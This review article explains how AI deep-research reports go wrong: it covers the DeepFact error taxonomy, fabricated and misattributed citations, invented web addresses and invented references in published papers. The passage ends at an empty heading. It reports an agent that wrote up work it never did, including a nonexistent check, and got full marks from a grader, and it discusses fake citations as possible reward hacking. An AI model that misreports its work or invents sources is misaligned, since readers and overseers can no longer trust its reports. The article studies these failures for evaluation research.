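# Factual errors in AI-written research reports: classifying them by collection, analysis and generalisation

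## Research reports, their claims and what counts as a factual error

A deep research system plans searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer one, and open-source versions exist. A single report can hold hundreds of checkable statements, and some of them are wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check sentences from fifteen such reports, and 27.0% of the sentences that the systems themselves had written lacked support. That figure probably overstates the rate for whole reports, because the sample favoured sentences that mattered to the argument or that an automatic check had already marked as doubtful.

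One way to sort these errors is by whether they arose in gathering the evidence (collection), reading and combining it (analysis), or widening it into a claim (generalisation). Huang and colleagues proposed the most detailed scheme of this kind, with 6 types of collection error, 9 of analysis and 7 of generalisation. Sorting errors requires first deciding what counts as one, which takes some work for a long report with citations.

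### How a system produces a report

Suppose a user asks whether later school starts are good for teenagers. Some systems first ask for missing details, such as which age group the user means. OpenAI's system does this, and Huang and colleagues imitated the step with a separate model when they generated reports for their study. The system then plans its research. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, describes how such systems break a complex question into steps and use what they find in earlier steps to guide further searches. Here the plan might split the question into sleep, school marks and road accidents. If a page on sleep mentions a large trial, the system can then search for that trial.

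The system sends queries to a search engine and opens some of the results. Designs differ most in how they read these documents, since long ones are expensive to process. GPT Researcher, an open-source system, uses only the passages closest in meaning to the question. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, a verifier, which is a program that looks for evidence about a claim and then gives a verdict. It follows much the same cycle as a report-writing system. A cheaper model summarises each document, and the verifier then queries the document with follow-up questions to recover details missing from the summary. After each round it checks whether it has enough evidence, then searches again or stops. It was limited to two rounds, with up to five queries in each and at most forty sources kept.

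A report-writing system instead ends the cycle by turning its notes into paragraphs and attaching links. Some systems divide the work among several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, directs the others and assembles the final report from what they send back, so it may never see the original pages.

Information can be lost at each handover. A forty-page study becomes a summary, the summary becomes a line in the notes, and the line becomes half a sentence in a paragraph about something slightly different. The reader gets the half-sentence and a link to the study. The summary and the notes are part of the trajectory, the recorded sequence of plans, searches, readings and notes that led to the report. The report does not include the trajectory.

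Huang and colleagues used three systems to write the fifteen reports that outside specialists checked: OpenAI's DeepResearch with o3, Google's Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open-source OpenDeepResearch with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. All three are well behind the models of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the definitions of error do not depend on the model.

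### Claims and verdicts

A claim is a statement in a report that someone can check against evidence. The usual unit is one sentence, copied word for word. Huang and colleagues always judge it in the context of the whole report, because sentences can depend on the ones around them. For example, no one can check "In that study, sleep improved" without knowing which study it refers to. Many older fact-checking programs split sentences into smaller pieces that can each be true or false. This gives a more detailed assessment, but the splitting introduces its own mistakes, so DeepFact keeps sentences whole.

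A claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is supported if the evidence covers every factual element and no equally credible source contradicts any part. The evidence may support the claim by inference, provided the inference is valid and anyone can follow it. A claim is contradictory if a reliable source refutes some part of it and no equally strong source supports that part. It is inconclusive if the evidence does not settle whether it is true, because nobody has published any, because good sources conflict, or because only a speculative leap connects the evidence to the claim. "Unsupported" covers both contradictory and inconclusive claims, so it does not distinguish claims that have been refuted from claims that may well be true.

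Most sentences in a research report make several assertions at once, and the worst of them decides. One contradicted part makes the whole sentence contradictory. If no part is contradicted but one is unresolved, the sentence is inconclusive. Ranking the verdicts contradictory < inconclusive < supported, one can write the rule for a sentence s with parts p₁ to pₙ as

v(s) = min(v(p₁), …, v(pₙ)).

Exact-match and F1 scores grade an answer by its overlap with a reference answer. One report sentence in the DeepFact material described them as common in short-answer question answering and less applicable as answers grow longer. DeepFact-Eval treated this as two assertions, found papers that backed each, and returned "supported", as the human checker had. If no paper had addressed long answers, the sentence would have been inconclusive, even with strong evidence for the first assertion.

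The rule penalises long sentences. If each part of a sentence had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a one-part sentence would fail 5% of the time and a five-part sentence about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Two systems with the same error rate per part can therefore have different shares of unsupported sentences because one writes longer sentences. Sentence-level comparisons between systems should mention this.

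Some sentences get no verdict because they make no claim that evidence could confirm or refute. Huang and colleagues exclude six kinds of such sentences. The examples here are invented to fit the question about school starts.

| Kind of sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Headings, previews and transitions | "The next part compares the trials." |
| Statements about plans or events still to come | "We will extend the comparison to primary schools." |
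| Research questions and hypotheses | "Do younger pupils benefit as well?" |
| Opinions and value judgements | "This is the more elegant of the two designs." |
| Bare citations and bibliographic details | "(Smith et al., 2024)" |
| Speculation and statements of vision | "Later starts could transform public health." |

It is not always clear which claims can be checked. When Huang and colleagues reviewed disputed labels in older datasets, they ruled that nobody can verify whether China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable", despite decades of high medal counts, because the word expresses a judgement. Yet they counted the advice that website owners should verify that their site is safe as supported, because it matches recognised best practice. A stricter reviewer could have ruled the advice unverifiable too.

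Because this rule leaves out bare citations, an invented entry in a reference list gets no verdict, even though it is one of the clearest faults a research report can have. It can be judged only when a sentence asserts something about the invented work, for instance that Smith and colleagues found a gain in sleep.

### Faithful to the source, and true

A reader who follows up a citation checks whether the source exists, whether it contains the statement, and whether the statement is true. A library catalogue or a working link shows whether the source exists. Whether it contains the statement is a question of faithfulness, which means a claim's agreement with the particular text it was written from. Whether the statement is true is a question of factuality, which means agreement with the best available evidence, whether or not the report cites it.

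A claim can match its cited source and still be false. One report in the DeepFact material discussed ways to grade long texts automatically and said that some research proposes training dedicated reward models for the purpose. (A reward model is a model trained to predict which outputs people will prefer.) The report cited a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, which does state that an earlier work by Zhang and colleagues had proposed such a model. DeepFact-Eval found that passage and returned "supported". The human checker went back to the earlier work, found that Zhang and colleagues had used existing language models as judges rather than training a dedicated reward model, and marked the claim "contradictory".

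The checker's verdict is open to dispute. The sentence refers only to "some research", so it would be true if even one other project had proposed training such a model. The checker evidently read the sentence together with its citation, as a claim about the work that Wu and colleagues were describing. On that reading the verdict is right. The report reproduced its source accurately, but the mistake was already in the source, so comparing the two would not have revealed it.

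In another case, one wrong adjective made a sentence false. A report on ways to test research agents gave the example of DeepResearcher, a 2025 agent, and stated that its test material consists of multi-hop question sets, among them Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and that a language model judges the answers. A multi-hop question requires the reader to join facts from more than one place, as in "Where was the director of this film born?" The report is right about which sets were used and about the judge, but researchers generally treat Natural Questions as single-hop because one passage is normally enough to answer each question. DeepFact-Eval passed the sentence, while the human checker marked all of it contradictory, as the rule for sentences with several parts requires.

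Whether that is too strict depends on what the reader needs. Someone who only wants to know how DeepResearcher was tested gets a nearly correct answer, but someone who is looking for a multi-hop test, and picks Natural Questions because of this sentence, has been misled about the thing they needed to know. The three verdicts don't distinguish between these cases. Huang and colleagues do grade the importance of claims, on a five-point scale from "irrelevant or off-topic" to "backbone claim", but they use it to choose which sentences to check. The scale measures how much the report depends on a sentence, not how much harm an error in it does.

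The definitions don't fully cover the opposite mismatch, a true claim with the wrong source. If the sentence names the source ("Smith and colleagues found that…"), the attribution is one of its assertions, so a wrong attribution makes the sentence false. If the sentence only ends in a link to an irrelevant page, the definition, read strictly, counts it as supported because some other source backs it, even though a reader who clicks the link won't find that support.

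Most automatic evaluation of research reports deals with faithfulness only. Han and colleagues take it further than most. Many sentences carry no citation because the supporting link stands a few sentences earlier, so their program works out which earlier sentences r₁ to rₙ a sentence s depends on and lets it inherit their citations. With C for the citations attached to a sentence, the set of sources to check is

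V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ … ∪ C(rₙ).

The program then opens those sources and checks whether they support the claim. One of the resulting scores, called "claim factuality", measures faithfulness in the terms used here, because the evidence comes from the report's own sources. This check excludes any claim for which the program finds no support anywhere in the report.

Huang and colleagues object that a check of this kind treats support from one text as support from the field, even though the cited text may be outdated, disputed or hand-picked. The reward-model sentence would pass such a check. Similarly, an older dataset of scientific claims labelled as supported the claim that medication for ADHD does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the cited evidence did report no increase. DeepFact-Eval reached a different verdict, based on newer studies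 with longer follow-up that found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. It is arguable whether a rise in cardiovascular disease overall refutes a claim about serious events, but checking only the original source would not have revealed the newer findings.

Still, people have a good financial reason to check citations instead of whole literatures. Han and colleagues put the cost of their entire evaluation at roughly $0.50 to $1.00 per report. DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1, cost $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. Human checking costs even more because a hard claim can take hours, and specialists working alone get many hard claims wrong.

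### Collection, analysis, generalisation

When a verdict shows that a claim failed, the three stages are meant to identify where the research went wrong. A collection error is a fault in what evidence the system gathered or whom it credited. An analysis error is a fault in reading, comparing or combining evidence. Huang and colleagues put the confusion over Natural Questions in this category. A generalisation error is a claim that is wider, stronger or more certain than its evidence allows.

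The individual error types came from mistakes Huang and colleagues saw in a pilot study. For the three stages, they cite two older works on how people search and reason, but neither work contains these stages.

Kuhlthau (1991), in *Inside the Search Process*, studied library users, starting with 26 high-school seniors who kept journals while they wrote term papers and ending with 385 people at 21 libraries. The resulting model has six stages: initiation, selection, exploration, formulation, collection and presentation. Collection comes fifth, after the searcher has settled on a focus, and means gathering material for that focus. Much of what a deep research system does when it collects evidence, such as reading around a topic to find out what there is, would therefore fall under exploration. The model describes what people feel, think and do at each stage, from confusion during exploration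 to growing confidence once they have a focus. It is not a theory of mistakes, and it has no stage of analysis or generalisation.

The other work, a 2005 paper by Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card on intelligence analysts, comes closer. Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, sets out the model that grew from that research. In a foraging loop, the analyst searches for, filters, reads and extracts information. In a sensemaking loop, the analyst builds up a picture that best fits the evidence. These loops correspond roughly to collection and analysis, but the model places reading a document in foraging, whereas Huang and colleagues count a misreading as an analysis error. The process ends in a product such as a briefing, with no separate step in which a finding becomes a broader claim. Rojo, in *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points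 for Analyst Technology*, a set of class slides on the 2005 paper, names the tendency to ignore disconfirming evidence as the usual cause of faulty analysis. This tendency resembles the cherry-picking in the later DeepFact scheme.

The three stages therefore derive only loosely from these two works. Both support the idea that research has phases, and Pirolli and Card's supports a division between finding and interpreting, but neither has a separate generalisation stage. Both also show that researchers return to earlier steps, which a list of three stages tends to hide. Pirolli describes a process full of back loops, and Kuhlthau's more experienced searchers described theirs as recursive. A deep research system also goes back each time it reads something and searches again, so a misreading in one round can determine what it looks for in the next. It is therefore safer to think of a stage as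 a kind of work than as a period of time.

A hypothetical study shows how a report can get the same evidence wrong at each stage. Four secondary schools in Norway move the start of the day from eight o'clock to nine for twelve weeks. Pupils had been sleeping 7 hours 10 minutes on school nights and now sleep 18 minutes longer, but their marks do not measurably change. A report that said this and cited the right study would be accurate.

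During collection, the system might attribute the result to a government survey that doesn't contain it. Or it might cite the study correctly but miss a larger trial, at forty schools, in which the extra sleep had disappeared within a year. Its sentence about the four schools would then be true and faithful to the source, so checking that sentence alone would reveal no error. The omission would cause an error only in claims that rely on the finding, such as a conclusion that the benefit lasts.

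In analysis, the system might report the 18 minutes of extra sleep as 18 per cent, which would be 77 minutes. It might also combine the extra sleep with another study, in which pupils who slept longer got better marks, and write that the later start raised marks at the four schools. The trial found no such rise, so the sentence contradicts the trial, even though both findings it combines have real sources.

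When generalising, the system might write that later school starts give teenagers more sleep. The study is real and the system has read it correctly, but twelve weeks of data from four schools are not enough to support a claim about teenagers in general. The right verdict on the claim depends on the other published research. If there is none, the claim is inconclusive. If a dozen good trials in other countries agree, it is supported, although the system should not have made it on the basis of one study. In the DeepFact study, the checkers chose an error type only for claims they had marked as unsupported, so an unjustified generalisation that happens to be true does not count as an error.

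## Fabricated and misattributed sources

In the school example, a system credited a correct result to a government survey that didn't contain it. It could also have credited it to a survey that nobody carried out. Either way, a reader would see a number followed by a source. Huang and colleagues treat misattribution and fabrication as two types of collection error.

Fabricated Source (code C-AU, for authenticity) is the citing of a source, author or quotation that does not exist. Mis-sourced Evidence (C-PV, for provenance) is the assigning of a real fact to the wrong author, venue or year. For example, a report might present a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) as a 2023 article in *Nature*.

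The two definitions don't cover a report that credits a real study with a finding nobody has ever made. C-AU, read strictly, doesn't apply because the study exists, and C-PV doesn't apply because it requires a real fact. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues describe collection errors more loosely and include "fabricated claims without any identifiable source". Under that description, the invented finding counts as a fabrication, unless the system garbled a number it had read, which is an analysis error.

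### Telling the faults apart

A citation can go wrong in several ways that look alike on the page, and each needs a different check.

| Fault | Check that exposes it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | Search for the exact title in a catalogue and in the journal's own contents list | C-AU |
| Real paper with wrong details | Compare the reference with the publisher's record | C-PV |
| Dead link to a page that once existed | Look for an old copy in a web archive | Neither |
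| Invented web address | Look in a web archive, then search for the title, because the paper itself may be real | C-AU if the source doesn't exist either |
| Real source that does not contain the claim | Open the source and read it | C-PV if the claim is true and comes from elsewhere |

The article title is usually the best part of a reference to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who collected references from ChatGPT on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Every invented reference combined a real journal with an article title that didn't exist, so checking only that the journal existed would have exposed none of them. Among the references to real papers, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 had errors in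 details such as the volume or page numbers.

It is not obvious how many wrong details make a citation of a real paper a fabrication. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still leads to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it leads to a different real work. Naboulsi concedes that this distinction could be criticised as arbitrary. DeepFact's scheme would more naturally classify a reference that leads to a different real work as Mis-sourced Evidence. Fabrication rates are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the studies define fabrication in the same way.

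### Two sentences from DeepFact

Huang and colleagues planted false sentences among the real ones to test their human checkers. They adapted one from a report on antibiotic resistance in farm soil. The original sentence credited Guo and colleagues (2025) with showing how transposons, pieces of DNA that can move around a genome, amplify acquired resistance. It credited Forsberg and colleagues (2012) with observing that the resistance genes some soil bacteria carry naturally are less mobile but can persist for decades. The planted version only swapped the two names.

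Most checks would miss this swap because both papers are real and plausibly related to the topic, and their years are right. Only someone who opens one of them and looks for the finding will notice. The biology in the sentence is unaffected, but a reader would date the transposon result thirteen years too early and might credit the wrong team. Because the sentence names the authors, the swap makes it false, which swapping two bare links would not have done.

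The other example is a real error from a report on drugs that prevent HIV infection. One of them, cabotegravir, is a long-acting injection that can replace a daily pill. According to the report, the PILLAR trial (2024) found that 75% of US participants preferred the injection, citing convenience and reduced stigma. The report's source was a press release from ViiV Healthcare, the drug's maker.

The human checker marked this as contradictory. The trial's registry entry listed an estimated completion date of December 2025, so the trial could not have produced final results in 2024. The press release was about two other groups of patients, the OPERA and Trio Health cohorts, and didn't mention PILLAR, a 75% preference, stigma or convenience. The checker added that other studies, such as HPTN 083, had reported similar preference rates.

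The argument about the date is weak, because trials can publish results before they finish and PILLAR did. A 2023 abstract, *1559. Healthcare Staff Perceptions of Feasibility and Acceptability*, reports survey answers collected from 86 staff at 17 clinics before the trial enrolled any patients. *P-1424. Patient Experiences at Month 6 after Initiation of Cabotegravir Long-Acting* (Holder, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2025) presented patients' six-month results in January 2025, eleven months before the trial's estimated completion date. The report said only that the trial "found" a preference, which interim data could have shown.

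The press release is better evidence of an error, since it doesn't contain the claim. But a "contradictory" verdict requires evidence that the claim is false, and its absence from one document doesn't show that. Unless PILLAR's published results give a different figure, "inconclusive" seems the better verdict. The checker's verdict is correct only if the citation counts as part of the claim.

The type of error is also uncertain, because it depends on where the 75% came from. If the system took the figure from another trial and attached the wrong name, the error is Mis-sourced Evidence. If no study found it, the system invented a finding and credited it to a real trial, which neither definition quite covers.

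A system can also report work it never did. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a test of AI agents on 100 research tasks, describes a report by DeepSeek's V4 Pro model that claimed the agent had coded two historical texts "in full", although the downloaded text broke off partway through. The report also described a catalogue of 44 passages as a check on the results, but the agent's code contained no such catalogue. An automatic grader gave the report full marks because it never compared the report with the code. The catalogue resembles a fabricated source, but a library search could not expose it because the only evidence is in the agent's trajectory.

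### Invented web addresses

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a study of the web addresses that AI systems cite. They took answers to 100 research questions that another team had already collected, and analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All ten date from 2025 or earlier. They requested each address and, if it failed, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages. If the archive had a copy, they called the address stale, meaning that the page had existed and gone offline. If it had none, they called the address hallucinated, the usual word for something an AI system has made up:

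hallucinated = failed − stale.

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of addresses failed and 3% to 13% counted as hallucinated. These are five of the ten systems:

| System | Addresses | Failed | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
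| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research systems invent addresses more often than models with a simple search function (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two deep research systems, and Gemini's supplied 73% of the addresses for that group. OpenAI's invented addresses at a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models. The difference may therefore reflect one Google product more than deep research in general.

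They also describe their estimates of hallucinated addresses as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the method can overcount. The archive lacks many real pages, and any of those that has gone offline counts as hallucinated. The method can also undercount, since some sites return a working page for any address, and an invented address there counts as live. The study doesn't establish which error is larger.

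The study also covers 168,021 web addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, of which 8.2% failed. These failures are not good evidence that the models invented addresses, because the researchers took the addresses from the output of the models' search tools, not from the text of the answers. A dead address in search results suggests that the search index was out of date.

### Working links that don't support the claim

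Newer models almost always link to a page that exists, but the usual fault is that the page doesn't support the sentence. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Their program downloads each linked page and gives separate scores of 0 or 1 for whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether the page supports the facts in that sentence. A language model judges the last two.

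For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The share of claims that the linked pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159, but the linked pages supported only 48% of its claims. These models were recent in the spring of 2026, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

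Only some of the failures, which make up between 23% and 61% of claims, are misattributions. A pair also scores 0 if the system misread the right page, if it overstated what it found there, or if the judge was uncertain. The program also applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the link may not have been meant to cover. The rate of misattribution is probably well below the failure rate, but the study gives no way to separate misattributions from other failures.

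### Invented references in print

Some invented references end up in paid reports. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), published in *Fortune*, describes a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for a Canadian provincial government on how to deal with a shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several studies that did not exist and attributed them to real researchers. It was alleged at the time that AI had produced them.

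Under DeepFact's definition these are fabricated sources, because the studies don't exist, although their supposed authors do. The real names make the invention harder to spot, because anyone who looks them up will find actual researchers. There are other cases. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, lists five times AI fabrications embarrassed governments, and Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, covers similar faults in a report by another large consultancy.

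Scientific papers give a better idea of scale because databases list most of the works they cite. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched two large databases for each title, used a language model to clean up badly formatted entries and remove non-academic ones, and looked for the remainder in Google Scholar. Even before chatbots, a small and stable share of references had no match, because of formatting problems or sources that the databases didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues treated that share as normal and attributed only the excess to AI. Put simply, if u is the share of references without a match and N is the number of references,

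invented references ≈ (u now − u before chatbots) × N.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and 0.39% on arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computing. It was 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed journal articles. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers across the four collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025 as a whole. Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted some AI suggestions without checking them.

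The method cannot identify which references are fabricated, and any other change that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. The link with AI has some independent support, because fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44). However, the method checks only titles, so it misses references that give a real title but the wrong authors.

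An audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published as a letter to *The Lancet* found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of biomedical papers citing a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

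Both audits found that invented references are becoming more common, but their estimates differ in size. Topaz's figure of one paper in 458 is 0.22%. In every archive that Zhao and colleagues studied, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by about 2 percentage points or more, roughly ten times as much. The audits covered different collections, but their methods probably explain more of the gap. Topaz's program flagged individual references as invented, and 91% of those flags were correct. That figure doesn't show how many invented references the program missed.

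Checking references by hand gives the most reliable counts, but also the smallest. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, examined 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were fabricated. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The other 434 suspicious references were not confirmed as fabricated, which shows why a reference should not be counted as fabricated just because a program can't find it.

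### Why systems do this

A language model can write a plausible reference or web address without looking anything up, since both follow regular patterns. Rao and colleagues found indirect signs of this in four OpenAI models with search. None of the failed addresses from these models had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models had made them up, but there were only about 20 to 35 such addresses per model. About two thirds of the failed addresses from OpenAI's deep research system had once worked, which suggests that it had copied them from real search results. Rao and colleagues suspect that the system may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect it.

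Training may also encourage models to invent sources. A base model has learned only to predict text, so developers give it further training, called post-training, to make it follow instructions and write answers that people prefer. If whoever rates the answers doesn't check the references, the model is rewarded as much for an invented one as for a real one. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to capture.

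Naboulsi tested this idea in November 2026, with 900 questions on law, science and medicine and a set of openly available models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. These models are small next to the leading commercial ones, and the questions tested what they had memorised. The share of answers with fabrications was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% after post-training. Naboulsi then compared how much a request for citations changed the rate in each group. With F for the fabrication rate,

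(F post-trained, asked − F post-trained, not asked) − (F base, asked − F base, not asked) = 47.8 percentage points.

The difference was 41.5 points when Naboulsi added three more models. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a much smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

Some questions had a real but obscure work as their answer, and others had no correct answer. A model that simply cannot recall references should behave much the same on both. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting, but this prediction failed too. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The results also fit a simpler explanation, that post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for a source it does not have will make one up. To settle the matter, someone would have to change the reward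 during training and see whether fabrication changes.

Misattribution needs a different explanation, because the source is real. Many search tools turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, q and d, and rank documents by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that search tools match papers to a claim by topic, not by whether the papers support it. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" will find papers that mention both, including papers that found no reduction. The argument is based on how the tools work, not on an experiment. It explains how an unsuitable paper gets retrieved, but a system that then read the paper properly could still reject it.

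Some systems may cite a paper without using it to write the answer. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and others, who found that for up to 57% of the citations in search-assisted answers, the model had written the sentence from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. If such a citation supports the sentence, it does so by chance.

Citations also seem to become less reliable as a model searches more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all links still worked. They suggest that models confuse sources when they have too many to keep track of. However, longer research may also produce more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong, and these results cover only two models. In systems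 with several agents, any agent may introduce the error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes to individual agents in three open-source systems.

### What link checking can fix

Broken and invented links are the easiest of these faults to repair. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that requests a URL and classifies it as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to three models as a tool so that the models could test their links and replace the bad ones before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

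Part of that fall may come from how the researchers counted. If the earlier figures use the lists that the search tools returned, as the main study did for these models, they include pages the models never cited. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% belonged to working sites. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed.

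A more direct remedy, which Rao and colleagues recommend as future work, is to let a system cite only addresses it has opened. This would rule out invented addresses, but the system could still cite the wrong page among those it had opened.

Link checking has the same limit. It would find nothing wrong with the PILLAR sentence, whose press release exists, or with the swap of Guo and Forsberg. A model that has to replace a dead link can also pass the check with any live page, even one that doesn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159, but more than half of its claims still failed when Onweller and colleagues compared them with their sources.

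### How human authors compare

Human authors also cite sources that don't support them. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that sources in medical articles could be misquoted, inapplicable or "occasionally even imaginary". In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) identified 46 studies of the problem, covering 32,000 quotations and references. They define a quotation error as a reference that does not support the author's claim, which is close to the fault that Onweller and colleagues measured.

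*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier review by the same pair (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), combined 28 studies and estimated an error rate of 25.4% (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%). Major errors affected 11.9% of quotations. The lowest estimate of the total error rate was 6.7%. Fewer than one in six of the problems involved indirect references, where an author cites a paper for something that paper took from another. The reward-model sentence in DeepFact contained a reference of this kind.

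By these figures, the best model in Onweller and colleagues' test, with 23% of claims unsupported, did about as well as medical authors, and the other ten commercial models did worse. The comparison is rough because people checked the journal articles and separated major from minor errors, while a language model checked the AI reports and failed anything uncertain. Medical papers and web pages also differ in how easy they are to misreport.

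The difference is much clearer for invented sources. In 2023, when chatbots were already available, Topaz and colleagues found an invented reference in only one biomedical paper in 2,828. Journal editors could therefore safely assume that a cited paper existed, even if it didn't say what the author claimed. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the apparently invented references remained in the journal versions. Editors' habit of assuming that cited papers exist may help to explain this.

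## Missing, outdated and unrepresentative evidence

A report can mislead even when every source exists and contains what the report attributes to it. The system may have missed studies that disagree, relied on a paper that the journal has since withdrawn, or drawn a conclusion about the world from evidence about one country. Huang and colleagues list four types of collection error in which every citation may be genuine.

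Omitted Counter-Evidence (C-CP) means leaving out accessible evidence that contradicts or qualifies a claim. Out-of-Date Source (C-CU) means relying on outdated or retracted sources without a caveat. A retracted paper is one that its journal has withdrawn after publication, usually because of serious error or misconduct. Biased Sampling (C-RE) means drawing on too narrow a range of evidence, such as sources from one language or region, which skews the conclusion. Contextual Mismatch (C-CX) means using evidence on the right topic but from a different field or task. The errors in this table are examples from DeepFact, and the near misses are invented.

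| Type | Principle violated | Error | Near miss that is not an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CP | Completeness | Citing one randomised trial and ignoring a larger meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that contradicts it | Citing three of ten trials that all agree |
| C-CU | Currency | Citing a 2019 draft although a 2024 version reversed it | Citing a 1911 census for the population in 1911 |
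| C-RE | Representativeness | Inferring global media trends from English-language news | Describing the English-language press from English-language news |
| C-CX | Contextual relevance | Supporting a legal claim with a system's accuracy on biomedical questions | Citing the biomedical accuracy as a comparison and labelling it as one |

Whether a source is out of date depends on its age and on the claim it is cited for. The 1911 census is the best evidence for 1911 but very poor evidence for today. Even a retracted paper can be the right source if the report cites it as an example of fraud.

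One bad search can cause several of these errors. A system that searches only in English and misses a contrary trial published in Norwegian has sampled too narrowly and also omitted counter-evidence. If it found the trial but left it out, the error occurred in the analysis.

### Why a citation check misses them

Checking a report's claims against their cited sources can't identify relevant studies that the report left out. A claim taken from a retracted paper passes the check because the paper still contains the finding. If the sources are a biased sample, every sentence may match its source, and the bias can be seen only by examining the whole set of sources.

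Contextual mismatch is a partial exception. If a sentence about law cites a result about medicine, a strict check should catch the error because the source doesn't support the sentence. The check would miss the mismatch only if the wording were vague enough to cover both fields, as in "such systems answer expert questions accurately".

Language models are poor at noticing omissions even when given all the evidence. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one accurate note and one copy containing a single error. They gave AI judges the consultation transcript and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the accurate one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omitted ones. Judges did better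 when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

Missing facts are easier to identify for a consultation, where the transcript contains them all, than for a research question, where someone has to search for them. A verifier can search beyond the bibliography, as DeepFact-Eval does, although Huang and colleagues report that it sometimes misses critical evidence too. An expert's reading list is the closest equivalent to a transcript for the literature as a whole. Retractions are easier to check, because a program can look up each reference in a database.

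### Papers that experts cite and systems miss

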